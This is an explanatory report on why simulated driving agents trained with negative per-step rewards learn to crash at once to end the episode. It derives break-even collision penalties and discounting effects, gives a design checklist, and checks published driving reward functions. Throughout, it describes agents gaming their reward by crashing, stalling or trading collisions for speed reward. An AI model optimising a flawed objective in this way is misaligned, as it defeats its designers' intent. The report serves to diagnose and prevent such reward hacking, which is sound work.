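# Driving agents that crash to end the episode: how negative per-step rewards cause it and how to prevent it

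## What it means for a car to crash to end an episode

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Many research groups train driving agents this way, mostly in simulators, where a collision damages nothing. Such an agent can learn to crash as early as possible when it loses reward at every moment on the road, because a collision ends the run and stops the losses.

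In a simple example, a simulated car loses 1 point at every time step, takes 50 steps to reach its destination, and earns nothing for arriving. If it collides with something, it loses 10 points for that step instead of 1, and the episode ends. The car scores −50 if it drives the whole way and −10 if it hits the nearest wall on its first step, so training that finds the highest score produces a car that crashes immediately. *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (Fernandes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated car at the University of Minho learned to crash as quickly as possible.

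### The parts of the problem

The *state* is the car's situation at a given step. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aradi, 2020) gives three numbers as the minimum for simple lane-keeping: distance from the lane centre, speed, and the angle between the car and the road. Other agents work from images, such as the 96 by 96 pixel picture the agent receives in Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, a standard practice environment. An *action* is what the agent does next, here a setting for steering, accelerator and brake. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is the only thing training changes.

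The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step. In the example, it is −1 on an ordinary step and −10 on a collision, so the *step penalty* c is 1 and the *collision penalty* P is 10. An *episode* is one run of the car, from its start until a collision, arrival, another stopping event or a time limit. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which the agent is trained to increase.

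Most learning algorithms give later rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step that the reward lies in the future:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86 when γ = 0.99. Discounting reduces the total penalty for a long drive much more than the penalty for an immediate crash, as the returns in the example show.

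| What the car does | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collides on the first step | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Drives 20 steps, then collides | −30 | −26.4 | −10 |
| Drives all 50 steps and arrives | −50 | −39.5 | −9.95 |

At a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, later losses count for so little that arriving is very slightly better than crashing. Few driving projects discount that heavily. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined ten published driving agents in detail. Eight used 0.99 (for one of the eight, the figure is its first author's best guess), one used 0.9 and one used 1. *MILER* (2026), a study of driving on unstructured terrain, also sets γ to 1 to prevent hasty driving, although this makes training harder.

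The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. For a policy of driving to the destination, without discounting, the first state of the example has a value of −50. With ten steps to go, the value is −10, and crashing and driving on have the same return. Closer to the destination, driving on is better. The incentive to crash therefore depends on how much loss remains. The *break-even penalty*, the collision penalty at which the two choices have equal return, falls as the car nears its destination.

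How the episode ends also affects the calculation. *Termination* is an ending that is part of the task. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, from the documentation for the widely used programming interface Gymnasium, gives task success, task failure and a robot falling down as examples. *Truncation* is an ending imposed from outside the task, usually by a time limit that keeps training runs to a manageable length. In *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026), which trains a racing car, leaving the track terminates the episode and a limit of 4,096 steps truncates it.

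After a termination, the learner counts all future reward as zero. After a truncation, it should still count the future reward it expected, because the task would have continued. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* states that a terminal state has a value of zero and a truncated state does not. Theorists often picture the terminal state as an *absorbing state*, which the agent never leaves and which yields zero reward at every step.

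In the example, every state on the road has a negative value, so the value of zero after a collision makes crashing attractive. The agent can reach that state at any time by taking a 10-point penalty. When the values on the road are positive, the same zero discourages crashing. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) describes a racing agent that earns positive reward for speed. Leaving the track cuts its future reward to zero, and that loss is enough to keep it away from the edge.

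### How training arrives at the crash

Early in training the policy is close to random, and the car hits things by chance at varying times. Suppose that in the example one episode ends in a collision on step 3, with a return of −12, and another on step 30, with a return of −39. A typical algorithm compares each return with its estimate and makes the actions that led to the better returns more probable, which here are the actions of the car that crashed on step 3. If an episode reaches the destination by luck, its return of −50 is the worst of the three, and the algorithm makes that way of driving less probable. After enough updates, the car turns into the wall at the start of the episode.

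The agent in this procedure does not need to represent "escape" or have any concept of a collision. It is maximising the score that its designers gave it. Researchers often call such behaviour "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". Knox and colleagues object that these terms "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a flawed measure. The objection matters in practice because a better learning algorithm would find the crash sooner.

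### Why designers charge for every step

The first reason for a per-step penalty is to discourage waiting. A car that never moves never hits anything, and *MILER* warns that an agent may settle on standing still because it looks like the safest policy. One of the agents that Knox and colleagues examined loses 0.1 per step "to encourage quickly reaching the goal". Another loses 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for crossing an intersection. In the *Car Racing* environment, the agent loses 0.1 per frame and gains 1,000 points, spread over the track, for a full lap, so a lap of 732 frames scores 926.8. Ilie and colleagues also train a car to recover from a skid, with a penalty of 0.01 per step to encourage a quick recovery. The car gains 100 for regaining control and loses 50 for leaving the lane.

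All four of these designs combine the per-step penalty with a reward for progress or success, which the minimal example lacks. Such a reward helps only if the agent can obtain it. Early in training, an agent that has never crossed the intersection has received the penalty many times but has not yet received the +1.

The second reason comes from control engineering, where engineers usually score a controller by its error, such as the distance between the car and the line it should follow, and look for the controller with the lowest total. Reinforcement learning maximises reward, so the designer multiplies the error by −1. An error measured this way is never negative, so the reward is never above zero. Lane-keeping is the usual case, and Aradi found that the rewards in lane-keeping studies almost always include the distance from the lane centre. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning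 for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reviewed about 100 papers that use the driving simulator CARLA and found that deviation from the lane centre was among the most common reward terms, along with collisions and speed.

Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, the reward documentation for the simulator highway-env, defines the parking reward as the negative of the weighted difference between the car's position, speed and heading and the target's. For most of the simulator's other tasks, the same page rules out negative rewards because they may lead an agent to end the episode early by colliding.

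A fixed time penalty applies to every agent, however well it drives, while an error penalty falls mainly on bad drivers and is zero for a car that holds the lane centre perfectly. With an error penalty, the incentive to crash should therefore be strongest early in training, when the agent drives badly and has not yet learned that good driving brings only small penalties.

### Why simulators end the episode at a collision

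A real drive stops after a serious collision, and most simulated drives do too. According to Aradi, an episode can end in failure because the agent can no longer complete the task or because it has made an unacceptable mistake. Both reasons apply to collisions and to leaving the road. A table in the review by Delavari and colleagues lists nearly 60 papers that use collision as an ending condition.

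Ending the episode at a crash also saves computing time. While a wrecked car sits against a barrier, it keeps producing data from which the agent learns nothing about driving, whereas a restart puts the car back on the road. Some designers end episodes more readily than the task requires. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) adds easily triggered endings, including any collision and any drift of more than 3.5 metres from the lane, to speed up learning. Other designs stop the car before an accident, when it comes too close to another vehicle or points too far off the track. According to Aradi, this signals failure to the agent earlier, though such rules need care.

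*DriveMLP* (2026) ends the episode with a fixed penalty when the car strays far from the recorded path of an expert driver. The agent earns reward for staying close to that path, but far from it the reward means little because the recorded traffic no longer responds sensibly to the car.

A crash does not have to end the episode. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), agents lose 0.75 points for each collision or road departure and then continue, so one episode can contain several. A crash there does not put the agent in a state where every later reward is zero.

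### Crashes with other causes

Most crashes in training happen for reasons other than escaping a step penalty. For example, the agent may lack skill. If the collision penalty in the example were 100 instead of 10, crashing at once would score −100 and arriving would score −50, so a car that still hit the wall would not yet have learned to drive. More training should then make collisions rarer, whereas in the original example it makes the car crash earlier.

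Published results often make it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from imperfect learning or from a reward that favoured them. Knox and colleagues looked at eight papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the lane centre. Only three reported the return of their trained agents, which helps distinguish these causes.

An agent may also accept a crash because the driving before it earned more points than the collision took away. Suppose the car in the example gained 1 point per step instead of losing it. If it drove 25 steps and then collided, it would score 25 − 10 = 15, while a parked car would score 0. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space, using nine published reward functions. Seven gave the crash the higher score, although almost anyone would choose the parked car.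 This is a serious fault, but it differs from crashing to end the episode, where the car gains by colliding sooner because each step loses points. The car with positive rewards gains from every step by which it delays the collision, and would score 50 if it avoided it altogether.

The same reward function can produce both situations. The agent that loses 0.1 per step to encourage haste also earns reward for speed, so at moderate speed it has a net gain at each step, and a collision would end those gains. When it is stuck behind a stopped vehicle, it earns nothing for speed and still loses 0.1 per step, so it is in the same position as the car in the minimal example until the queue moves.

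## Calculate whether crashing pays before training

Before running any simulation, a designer can check whether a reward function favours crashing by comparing the return from crashing now with the return from driving on. The calculation needs only the step penalty c, the collision penalty P, the discount factor γ, the length of the drive and the reward for arriving. A particular training run may not find the higher-scoring behaviour, but crashing is easy to find because a car can hit something from almost anywhere on the road.

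### A constant step penalty and no destination

The simplest case is a car that loses c at every step and has nowhere to arrive, such as a lane-keeping car on a closed loop. As in the first example, a collision costs P in place of c. A car that drives for k steps and then collides has the return

−(c + γc + … + γᵏ⁻¹c) − γᵏP

The terms in brackets form a geometric series, which adds up to c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). Putting in this sum and collecting the terms that contain γᵏ gives

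return of crashing after k steps = −c/(1 − γ) + γᵏ × (c/(1 − γ) − P)

The term −c/(1 − γ) is the return from driving forever, and the other term is the change caused by crashing. The factor γᵏ shrinks as k grows. If P is smaller than c/(1 − γ), the bracket is positive and the return is highest when the car crashes immediately, at k = 0. If P is larger, the bracket is negative and the return is highest when the car never crashes. A delayed crash is never better than both of these choices.

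Comparing a crash now with a crash one step later gives the same break-even penalty, c/(1 − γ). Postponing the crash by one step adds a penalty of c but reduces the discounted crash penalty from P to γP. Postponing is therefore worthwhile when (1 − γ)P is greater than c.

Some simulators also apply the step penalty on the collision step, so the total penalty for a crash is P + c. This lowers the break-even penalty by c.

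| Discount factor γ | Break-even penalty for c = 1 | If the collision step also costs c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 |

Without discounting (γ = 1), an endless drive has an unlimited loss, so no finite crash penalty can outweigh it. If the drive has T steps left, continuing loses cT, so the break-even penalty is cT, or c(T − 1) if the collision step also adds a loss of c.

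Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement*, prove a theorem with the same threshold for tasks without randomness, where every step has the same reward and the designer can set the terminal state's value. When that value crosses the constant reward divided by (1 − γ), the ranking of long and short episodes by discounted return reverses. With a reward of −c and a terminal value of −P, the threshold is the break-even penalty, P = c/(1 − γ). For tasks with negative rewards, they advise raising the terminal value so that the agent ends the episode as quickly as possible. This is good advice for a maze whose only exit is the goal, but on a road where hitting a wall also ends the episode, raising the value of every ending would make hitting the wall more attractive.

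### Adding a reward for arriving

Most driving tasks have a destination. Let G now stand for the reward for arriving, and let the destination be N steps away. The car pays c for N steps and then receives G, discounted N times. Crashing now has a higher return than arriving when

P < c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) − γᴺG

The right-hand side is the new break-even penalty. At γ = 1 it becomes cN − G. If this penalty is negative, arriving is better than crashing even with no crash penalty.

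The running example is a car that loses 0.1 per step and is 200 steps from its destination. The table gives its break-even penalty for arrival rewards of 10 and 100.

| Discount factor γ | Break-even penalty, G = 10 | Break-even penalty, G = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −80 |
| 0.99 | 7.3 | −4.7 |
| 0.97 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With γ = 1 and an arrival reward of G = 10, the step penalties total 20, so the car's return is −10 and crashing is better if the collision penalty is below 10. With γ = 0.99, the step penalties total 8.66 and the arrival reward is worth 1.34, so the return is about −7.3. With γ = 0.9, the step penalties total 1.0 and the arrival reward is worth almost zero, so the return is about −1.0.

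The designer needs only to compare an immediate crash with arrival, not to test crashes at every later step. If P is above c/(1 − γ), each extra step of driving before a crash raises the return, and arriving raises it further. If P is below c/(1 − γ), an immediate crash gives a higher return than a later one.

Whether crashing has the higher return depends on how far the car is from its destination. With γ = 0.99, G = 10 and a collision penalty of 5, crashing is better only when the destination is at least 138 steps away. A fully trained agent would therefore crash at the start of the 200-step drive but complete the drive if it began halfway. A test that starts the car near its destination would miss the problem.

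### Why discounting can remove the incentive or create it

Discounting shrinks the arrival reward as well as the future step penalties, so it can also make continuing to drive less attractive. In the university lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) interprets the discount factor as the chance of reaching the next step. A γ of 0.9 then means a 10% chance, at every step, that there is no next step. On this reading, the car in the running example has about a 13% chance of reaching its destination when γ = 0.99 and about a 0.2% chance when γ = 0.97. The discounted value of an arrival reward of 100 is 13.4 in the first case and 0.23 in the second.

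Lowering γ shrinks the arrival reward faster than the total step penalty, because the reward comes after all 200 steps, while the penalties begin at once and the early ones keep most of their weight. With G = 100 and a collision penalty of 3, arriving has the higher return at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.975 the break-even penalty is 3.3, so crashing is better. At γ = 0.95 the break-even penalty is 2.0, so driving on is better again. A designer who lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.975 to make training more stable could therefore create an incentive to crash without changing the rewards.

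Lowering γ far enough removes the incentive to crash, but it may also leave the agent little reason to drive. With γ = 0.9, G = 10 and a collision penalty of 2, crashing is clearly worse than arriving. However, standing still for ever also loses 1.0 in discounted reward, which differs from the result of arriving by less than a hundred-millionth of a point. No learning algorithm could detect that difference amid the random variation in training.

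Raising γ towards 1 is not a general solution either. In the running example with G = 10, it raises the break-even penalty from 7.3 to 10. Yin and colleagues also construct a three-state task in which the policy with the highest discounted return circles forever, no matter how close γ is to 1, even though its undiscounted losses grow without limit. The task is artificial because one of its rewards is set equal to γ, but it is a reason to calculate the result for the γ used in training.

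Knox and colleagues leave out discounting when they compare driving rewards because they regard it as part of the learning method, not the task. This suits judging how a reward function defines good driving, but to predict what an agent will learn, the designer should use the γ in the training configuration. It is useful to calculate the return both with and without discounting, since a large difference means that the incentive to crash depends on a training setting.

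### Changing the length of a time step

Shortening the simulator's time step to give the car finer control changes the task if c and γ stay the same. Suppose the steps in the running example last 100 milliseconds, so the drive takes 20 seconds. If the designer halves the step to 50 milliseconds, the car takes 400 steps to arrive and loses 2 points per second instead of 1. The learner also discounts rewards more heavily per second, because it multiplies by γ twice as often.

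As a rule of thumb, an agent takes account of rewards up to about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, which is 10 seconds at 100 milliseconds per step but 5 seconds at 50. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) describe this shortening in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*. They propose fixing the discount and the reward per unit of time, then converting both to the step length. Halving the step means taking the square root of γ and halving c.

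| Setting | Decisions to arrive | c per decision | γ per decision | Break-even, G = 10 | Break-even, G = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms steps | 200 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 7.3 | −4.7 |
| 50 ms steps, c and γ unchanged | 400 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| 50 ms steps, c and γ converted | 400 | 0.05 | 0.995 | 7.3 | −4.8 |
| 100 ms steps, each action repeated four times, rewards added up | 50 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 9.7 | −44.7 |

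In the last column, arriving is originally better than crashing even with no crash penalty. Halving the time step without converting anything makes crashing better than arriving whenever the penalty is below 8.0. The conversion restores the original figures almost exactly.

Only the step penalty should shrink with the step. The collision penalty and the arrival reward are one-off amounts, but a program that multiplies every reward by the step length would halve them too. In the example with G = 10, a collision penalty of 10 is above the break-even of 7.3. Halving reduces both the penalty and the arrival reward to 5 and raises the break-even to about 8.0, so the agent gets a higher return by crashing.

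Converting γ is easier if the designer states it per second. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot with 30-millisecond steps, for which a discount factor of 0.5 per second is about 0.98 per step. The γ of 0.99 in the running example is about 0.90 per second. The designer can instead choose how many seconds ahead the agent should look. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) sets 1/(1 − γ) equal to that time divided by the interval between decisions. Looking 10 seconds ahead with 50-millisecond steps gives 200 steps and a γ of 0.995, as in the table.

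Converting γ when the step length changes can make an agent learn less well. In *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2023) used PPO, a common learning algorithm, to train a simulated reaching arm with steps of 4 to 64 milliseconds. Converting γ made the results worse at the shorter steps, perhaps because the learning signal became noisier. They therefore recommend converting γ only when steps become longer. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, a 2026 study of tasks with uneven time steps, found that multiplying rewards by the elapsed time did not help and often hurt. Both findings concern how well agents learned, so the arithmetic of the break-even penalty still holds. A designer who leaves γ unchanged to help learning needs to recalculate the break-even penalty and may have to change the rewards.

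Many driving agents hold each action for several simulator steps, which reduces the number of decisions. One of the agents that Knox and colleagues examined decides every 400 milliseconds, receives the sum of four 100-millisecond rewards, and applies γ = 0.99 once per decision. With those settings, the running example has only 50 decisions and less discounting per second. The break-even penalty for G = 10 rises to 9.7, close to the undiscounted 10, because discounting shrinks the step penalties less. For G = 100, arriving becomes much more attractive because discounting takes far less from the arrival reward.

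The result also depends on how the program combines the rewards. *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (2018) averages the rewards over the held period instead of adding them. Averaging keeps the step penalty at 0.1 per decision, so the penalties for 50 decisions total 5 points instead of 20. In the running example, arriving would then be better than even a crash with no penalty at γ = 0.99, as long as the designer adds the arrival reward in full instead of averaging it.

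Holding actions also reduces the agent's control. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) derives a limit on how much return an agent can lose by repeating actions and shows that easier learning over a shorter horizon may offset this loss. At 50 km/h, a car covers more than five metres in 400 milliseconds, so the loss could matter in traffic.

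### Rewards that vary from step to step

When the penalty depends on speed or lane position, a single c can't represent it. In general, crashing now gives the agent a higher return than continuing when −P is greater than the value of the current state under the best policy available to the agent. The constant-penalty formulas are special cases in which that value is easy to calculate.

Comparing the crash penalty P with an upper and a lower limit is often enough to tell whether crashing raises the return. If P is greater than the largest possible step penalty divided by (1 − γ), postponing a crash always raises the return. If the drive has no end and P is less than the smallest possible step penalty divided by (1 − γ), crashing always gives a higher return than driving on. For a drive with at least N steps left and no reward for arriving, this lower limit falls to the smallest step penalty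 multiplied by (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). If P is between the upper and lower limits, the designer has to estimate values for particular states.

The best policy may also be far better than the agent's current one. Suppose a skilled lane-keeper loses 0.02 per step and a beginner loses 0.5, with γ = 0.99 and a collision penalty of 10. If they drive forever, the skilled driver loses a discounted total of 2 and the beginner loses 50. The best policy is to keep driving, but the beginner would improve its return by crashing at once, and it might never practise long enough to become skilled.

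*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows how penalties and early endings create the same trap in a simpler system, an inverted pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. The study plots the score for different settings of the controller. If the score consists of penalties and the episode ends when the pendulum tips too far, the plot has a false optimum at which the controller tips the pendulum over to stop the penalties. Balancing is still the better solution, but a learning algorithm that improves its policy in small steps could settle on tipping over. Adding a separate penalty for ending the episode, or a bonus for each step before the end, made the plot much smoother.

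A designer should therefore do the calculation twice, once with the losses of a good driver and once with those of an untrained driver. If crashing earns more reward than driving well, it is the correct solution to the task as written. If it earns more only than untrained driving, the agent may still learn to crash during training, but better exploration or a better starting policy might prevent this.

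Rewards can also be negative for a time and positive afterwards. For example, a car stuck behind a stopped vehicle might lose 0.1 per step until the road clears, when its state will have a value of +5. With γ = 0.99, the break-even penalty for a wait of m steps is 10 − 15γᵐ. For a wait of 30 steps it is negative, so waiting is better than crashing even with no collision penalty. For 100 steps it is 4.5. With a collision penalty of 3, crashing gives a higher return than waiting once the wait reaches 76 steps, or 7.6 seconds at 100 milliseconds per step, and a traffic light could easily hold a car for longer.

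### When the car may not arrive

The formulas so far assume that a car that keeps driving will arrive. In practice, it may arrive with probability p and otherwise collide halfway. Knox and colleagues treat such cases as a gamble and find the p at which its expected return equals that of a certain outcome. In their illustration, a parked car scores −5, a crash −10 and an arrival 10. The expected returns are equal at p = 0.25, so driving has a higher expected return than parking whenever more than one drive in four succeeds.

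Their certain outcome is a parked car, because they are testing how much risk a reward function accepts. To test for crashing early, the designer can put an immediate crash in its place. Attempting the drive then has the higher return when

p × (return of arriving) + (1 − p) × (return of crashing halfway) > −P

The collision penalty appears on both sides because the car also receives it when an attempt fails. In the running example with G = 10, solving for P gives these break-even penalties.

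| Chance of arriving | Break-even penalty, γ = 1 | Break-even penalty, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 7.3 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 20 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 100 | 9.6 |
| 0% | none is large enough | 10 |

Without discounting (γ = 1), a car that is bound to crash receives the same collision penalty P whenever it crashes, and every step before the crash lowers its return further. Raising P therefore cannot make it drive on. The agent needs some early successes, or a different reward, before a collision penalty can steer it away from an immediate crash. With discounting, the penalty counts for less the later the crash happens, so a penalty above c/(1 − γ), here 10, is enough to make driving on better than crashing immediately, whatever the driver's skill.

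When the length of the drive is also uncertain, the designer should average the returns, not the lengths. If half of the drives take 100 steps and half take 300, averaging the returns at γ = 0.99 gives a break-even penalty of 5.8, while using the average length of 200 steps gives 7.3. If the agent can tell the routes apart, each needs its own calculation. The break-even penalty is 2.7 for the short route and 9.0 for the long one, so with a collision penalty of 5 the highest-scoring agent would complete the short drives and crash on the long ones.

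### A procedure for designers

The best action can differ between neighbouring states, so checking the average state is not enough. Gao illustrates this with a robot on a grid of three rows and four columns, where one exit gives +1 and another gives −1. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, the robot takes a long way round to avoid the −1 exit. With a penalty of more than about 1.63 per step, it generally heads for the nearest exit, which is the −1 exit from most of the top row and the +1 exit from the bottom row.

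A designer can check a driving task in six steps.

1. Write down every reward term, the discount factor, the events that end an episode and the time between decisions, taking them from the code. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail reported all of these fully.
2. Work out the largest net loss per decision, including any repeated actions, and divide it by (1 − γ). If the collision penalty is greater than the result, crashing early does not pay in any state, and the calculation can stop here. If γ = 1, this shortcut is not available.
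3. Otherwise, calculate the break-even penalty for the start that is farthest from the destination, using the longest route in the training set.
4. Do the same for states in which the car loses reward without making progress, such as a queue, a red light, a blocked road or a skid. Include states from which it rarely arrives.
5. Run an untrained policy for a few episodes, measure its average loss per decision, and repeat the calculation with that figure. Then pass four scripted drives through the actual reward code: an immediate crash, a crash halfway, a successful drive and a car that stays parked. Compare their discounted returns.
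6. Recalculate after any change to the rewards, the discount factor, the step length, the number of repeated actions or the routes. A constant added to every step's reward simply changes c, and the same formulas apply.

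## Check published driving rewards with the same calculation

The same calculation shows how close published driving reward functions come to rewarding an early crash. Most of the material comes from Knox and colleagues, who reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. The 19 include every such paper they found in leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from venues that specialise in driving. They studied ten closely and asked those papers' authors for missing details. They could estimate returns for nine of the ten. In the tenth, a collision appears to be impossible and the task never ends.

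### What the halfway-crash test measures

Seven of the nine reward functions rank crashing halfway above staying parked, usually because of a large reward for speed or progress. One agent, published by Liang and colleagues in 2018, receives points equal to its speed in km/h every 100 milliseconds. Driving half a kilometre at 60 km/h earns it 18,000 points, while a crash and one second in the oncoming lane together subtract 1,100.

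Only two reward functions rank the parked car higher, and Knox and colleagues applied the gamble from the previous section to both. Under the stricter one, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car covers at least about 1 km per collision. They estimate that one collision per km is about 2,000 times the rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

A harsh collision penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly not to move at all, so a designer might defend a mild one. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they prefer to give the agent a better starting policy or raise the collision weight gradually during training.

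Neither test shows whether crashing early gives a higher total reward, because the car has already collected half the rewards of the drive. Checking this requires a third case, in which the car crashes immediately.

### Adding an immediate crash

The table's returns for an immediate crash were calculated for this report from the reward terms in Knox and colleagues' appendix. The other figures are Knox and colleagues' estimates, apart from one correction to LeTS-Drive explained below. All figures are undiscounted.

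| Agent | Completes the drive | Crashes halfway | Crashes at once | Stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | 1,225 | 601.5 | about −11 | −50 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | 549.6 | 174.8 | −50 | −3,711 |
| Isele and colleagues, 2018 | 0.8 | −10.1 | about −10 | −1 |
| LeTS-Drive, 2019 | −31 | about −2,342 | −500 or lower | −120 |

Crashing immediately scores higher than standing still for the first two agents, but completing the drive scores higher than both for all four. The order stays the same with the discount factors used in training. With discounting, standing still loses about 29 points for Chen's agent, 991 for Wang's and 0.6 for Isele's. LeTS-Drive does not use discounting.

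The other five reward functions have no fixed per-step penalty, and a parked car scores zero or slightly more. Crashing immediately therefore never scores meaningfully higher than parking. It doesn't score higher than a good drive under any of the nine reward functions.

#### Chen 2019: a charge for time and a reward for speed

The agent from the first section that loses 0.1 points per step drives through a roundabout in 100-millisecond steps. It loses 10 points for a collision, plus 1 if it leaves its lane. Its speed reward per step equals its speed in metres per second, up to 5 points, and falls again at higher speeds. A car that stands still for the full 50 seconds loses 50 points, and one that crashes at once loses about 11.

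Any speed above 0.1 metres per second earns more reward than the step penalty removes, so the agent has an easy alternative to standing still or crashing. Even a blocked car should usually wait, because it gains 49 points per second once the road clears. Crashing has the higher return only if the blockage lasts for about 49 of the 50 seconds.

Leaving the lane also ends the episode, and its penalty is only 1 point, which is smaller than the penalty for a collision. A designer who checks only the collision penalty would miss this.

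Two later papers use similar reward functions. *Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning with Expert Demonstrations for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) keeps the step penalty of 0.1 and the collision penalty of 10, so standing still for 100 steps loses as much reward as a collision. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same first author as the 2019 paper, keeps the step penalty at 0.1 but raises the collision penalty to 200, so a car would have to stand still for 2,000 steps to lose as much as it would in a collision.

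*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) also uses 200. It warns that too large a penalty for straying from the lane tends to cause the opposite failure, in which the car waits for the episode to run out.

#### Wang 2020: a penalty for missing the target speed

*Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent trained to choose manoeuvres, which a conventional motion planner carries out. The reward for each manoeuvre is the planner's cost multiplied by −1. According to the appendix by Knox and colleagues, the cost includes the difference between the car's speed and a target speed, and the car gains up to 7.5 points per second for keeping its distance from other vehicles.

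With a target of 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), a stationary car loses about 10 points per second, so it loses as many points in five seconds as in a collision. At the training discount of 0.99, a blocked car with the whole route ahead of it gets a higher return by crashing if the wait will exceed about 37 seconds. Here again, the car can end the episode with a smaller penalty than a collision by leaving the lane (1 point) or running a red light (10 points).

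These results assume a fixed target speed, but the agent's actions raise or lower it. When the target is below 6.5 metres per second, standing still earns points. If the target can fall to 1 metre per second, a stationary car gains 5.5 points per second, or 1,930 over the 360-second episode after the penalty for running out of time. That is more than three times the return for completing the drive, so an agent trained with this reward function is more likely to stall than to crash.

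#### Isele 2018: a collision penalty far above the losses

This is the intersection agent from the first section. With its step penalty of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the penalties of an endless drive add up to 1 point. The collision penalty of 10 is ten times this break-even penalty, so crashing early does not increase the return in any state. Even without discounting, the step penalties add up to only 3 points in the longest episodes, which last 60 seconds, or 300 steps.

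#### LeTS-Drive: every drive has a negative return

LeTS-Drive, by Cai and colleagues, steers a car through crowds. The car gets no reward for arriving, and it loses 0.1 per step plus another 0.1 whenever it accelerates or brakes. Even a perfect drive therefore has a negative return, as in the minimal example at the start. The collision penalty prevents early crashes. It is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, so any collision loses the car at least 500 points, while it can lose at most 240 in other ways during a 120-second episode.

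The printed total for the halfway crash, −515.71, appears to leave out the speed term. Including it at the average speed of 1.35 metres per second gives a total of about −2,342. Knox and colleagues' break-even success rate of 96.17% matches this larger loss, while the printed total would give about 82%. The error does not change the ranking, since even −500 is far below −120.

The agent uses γ = 1, so the safety margin depends on the time limit. Without a limit, a parked car would lose 500 points in a little over eight minutes, and after that it would have lost more than a car that had a gentle collision at the start. The learner also discards every episode that reaches the limit, so it never learns directly from the −120 that a parked car receives.

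### Two reward functions from 2026

Neither of the following papers contains these calculations, which use the reward terms and stopping rules that each one publishes.

#### A fixed-route study in CARLA

Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, trained agents in two simulated towns and tested them in two others, with no other traffic. At each step of 0.05 seconds, the car gains 50 times its progress along the route. It loses points for

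- distance from the reference path: 10 times the squared distance in metres, up to 22.5
- heading error: up to 12.5
- speed: 1 point for each unit above or below a target of 5, evidently in metres per second, and 2 for each unit of sideways speed
- reversing: 2
- driving below 1 km/h: 2, rising to 50 after ten seconds
- being in the wrong lane or off the road: 20
- crossing a lane marking: 5
- time: 0.05.

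The agent receives −500 for a collision and +200 for arriving. The episode ends when the agent arrives, passes the goal, collides, or spends one second off the road, three seconds in the wrong lane or ten seconds almost stationary. It also ends after 2,000 steps.

A car standing still in the correct position loses 5 + 2 + 0.05 = 7.05 points per step. After about 3.5 seconds, it has lost as many points as the collision penalty. The table gives undiscounted returns. It uses a 100-metre drive as the successful case because the best agent's test drives in one town averaged about that distance.

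| What the car does | Return |
|---|---|
| Completes 100 m perfectly, progress measured in metres | 5,180 |
| Completes 100 m perfectly, progress measured as a fraction of the route | 230 |
| Hits something at once | about −507 |
| Stands still until the ten-second rule ends the episode | about −1,458 |
| Stays in the wrong lane until the three-second rule ends the episode | about −2,550, before any reward for progress |

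Crashing again has a higher return than standing still but a lower return than good driving. The wrong-lane result is more worrying because the agent receives no directions, so at a junction it may take a branch that the reference path does not follow. If it cannot get back within three seconds, crashing early has a higher return than driving on, even if progress is measured in metres and the car earns the maximum reward for it.

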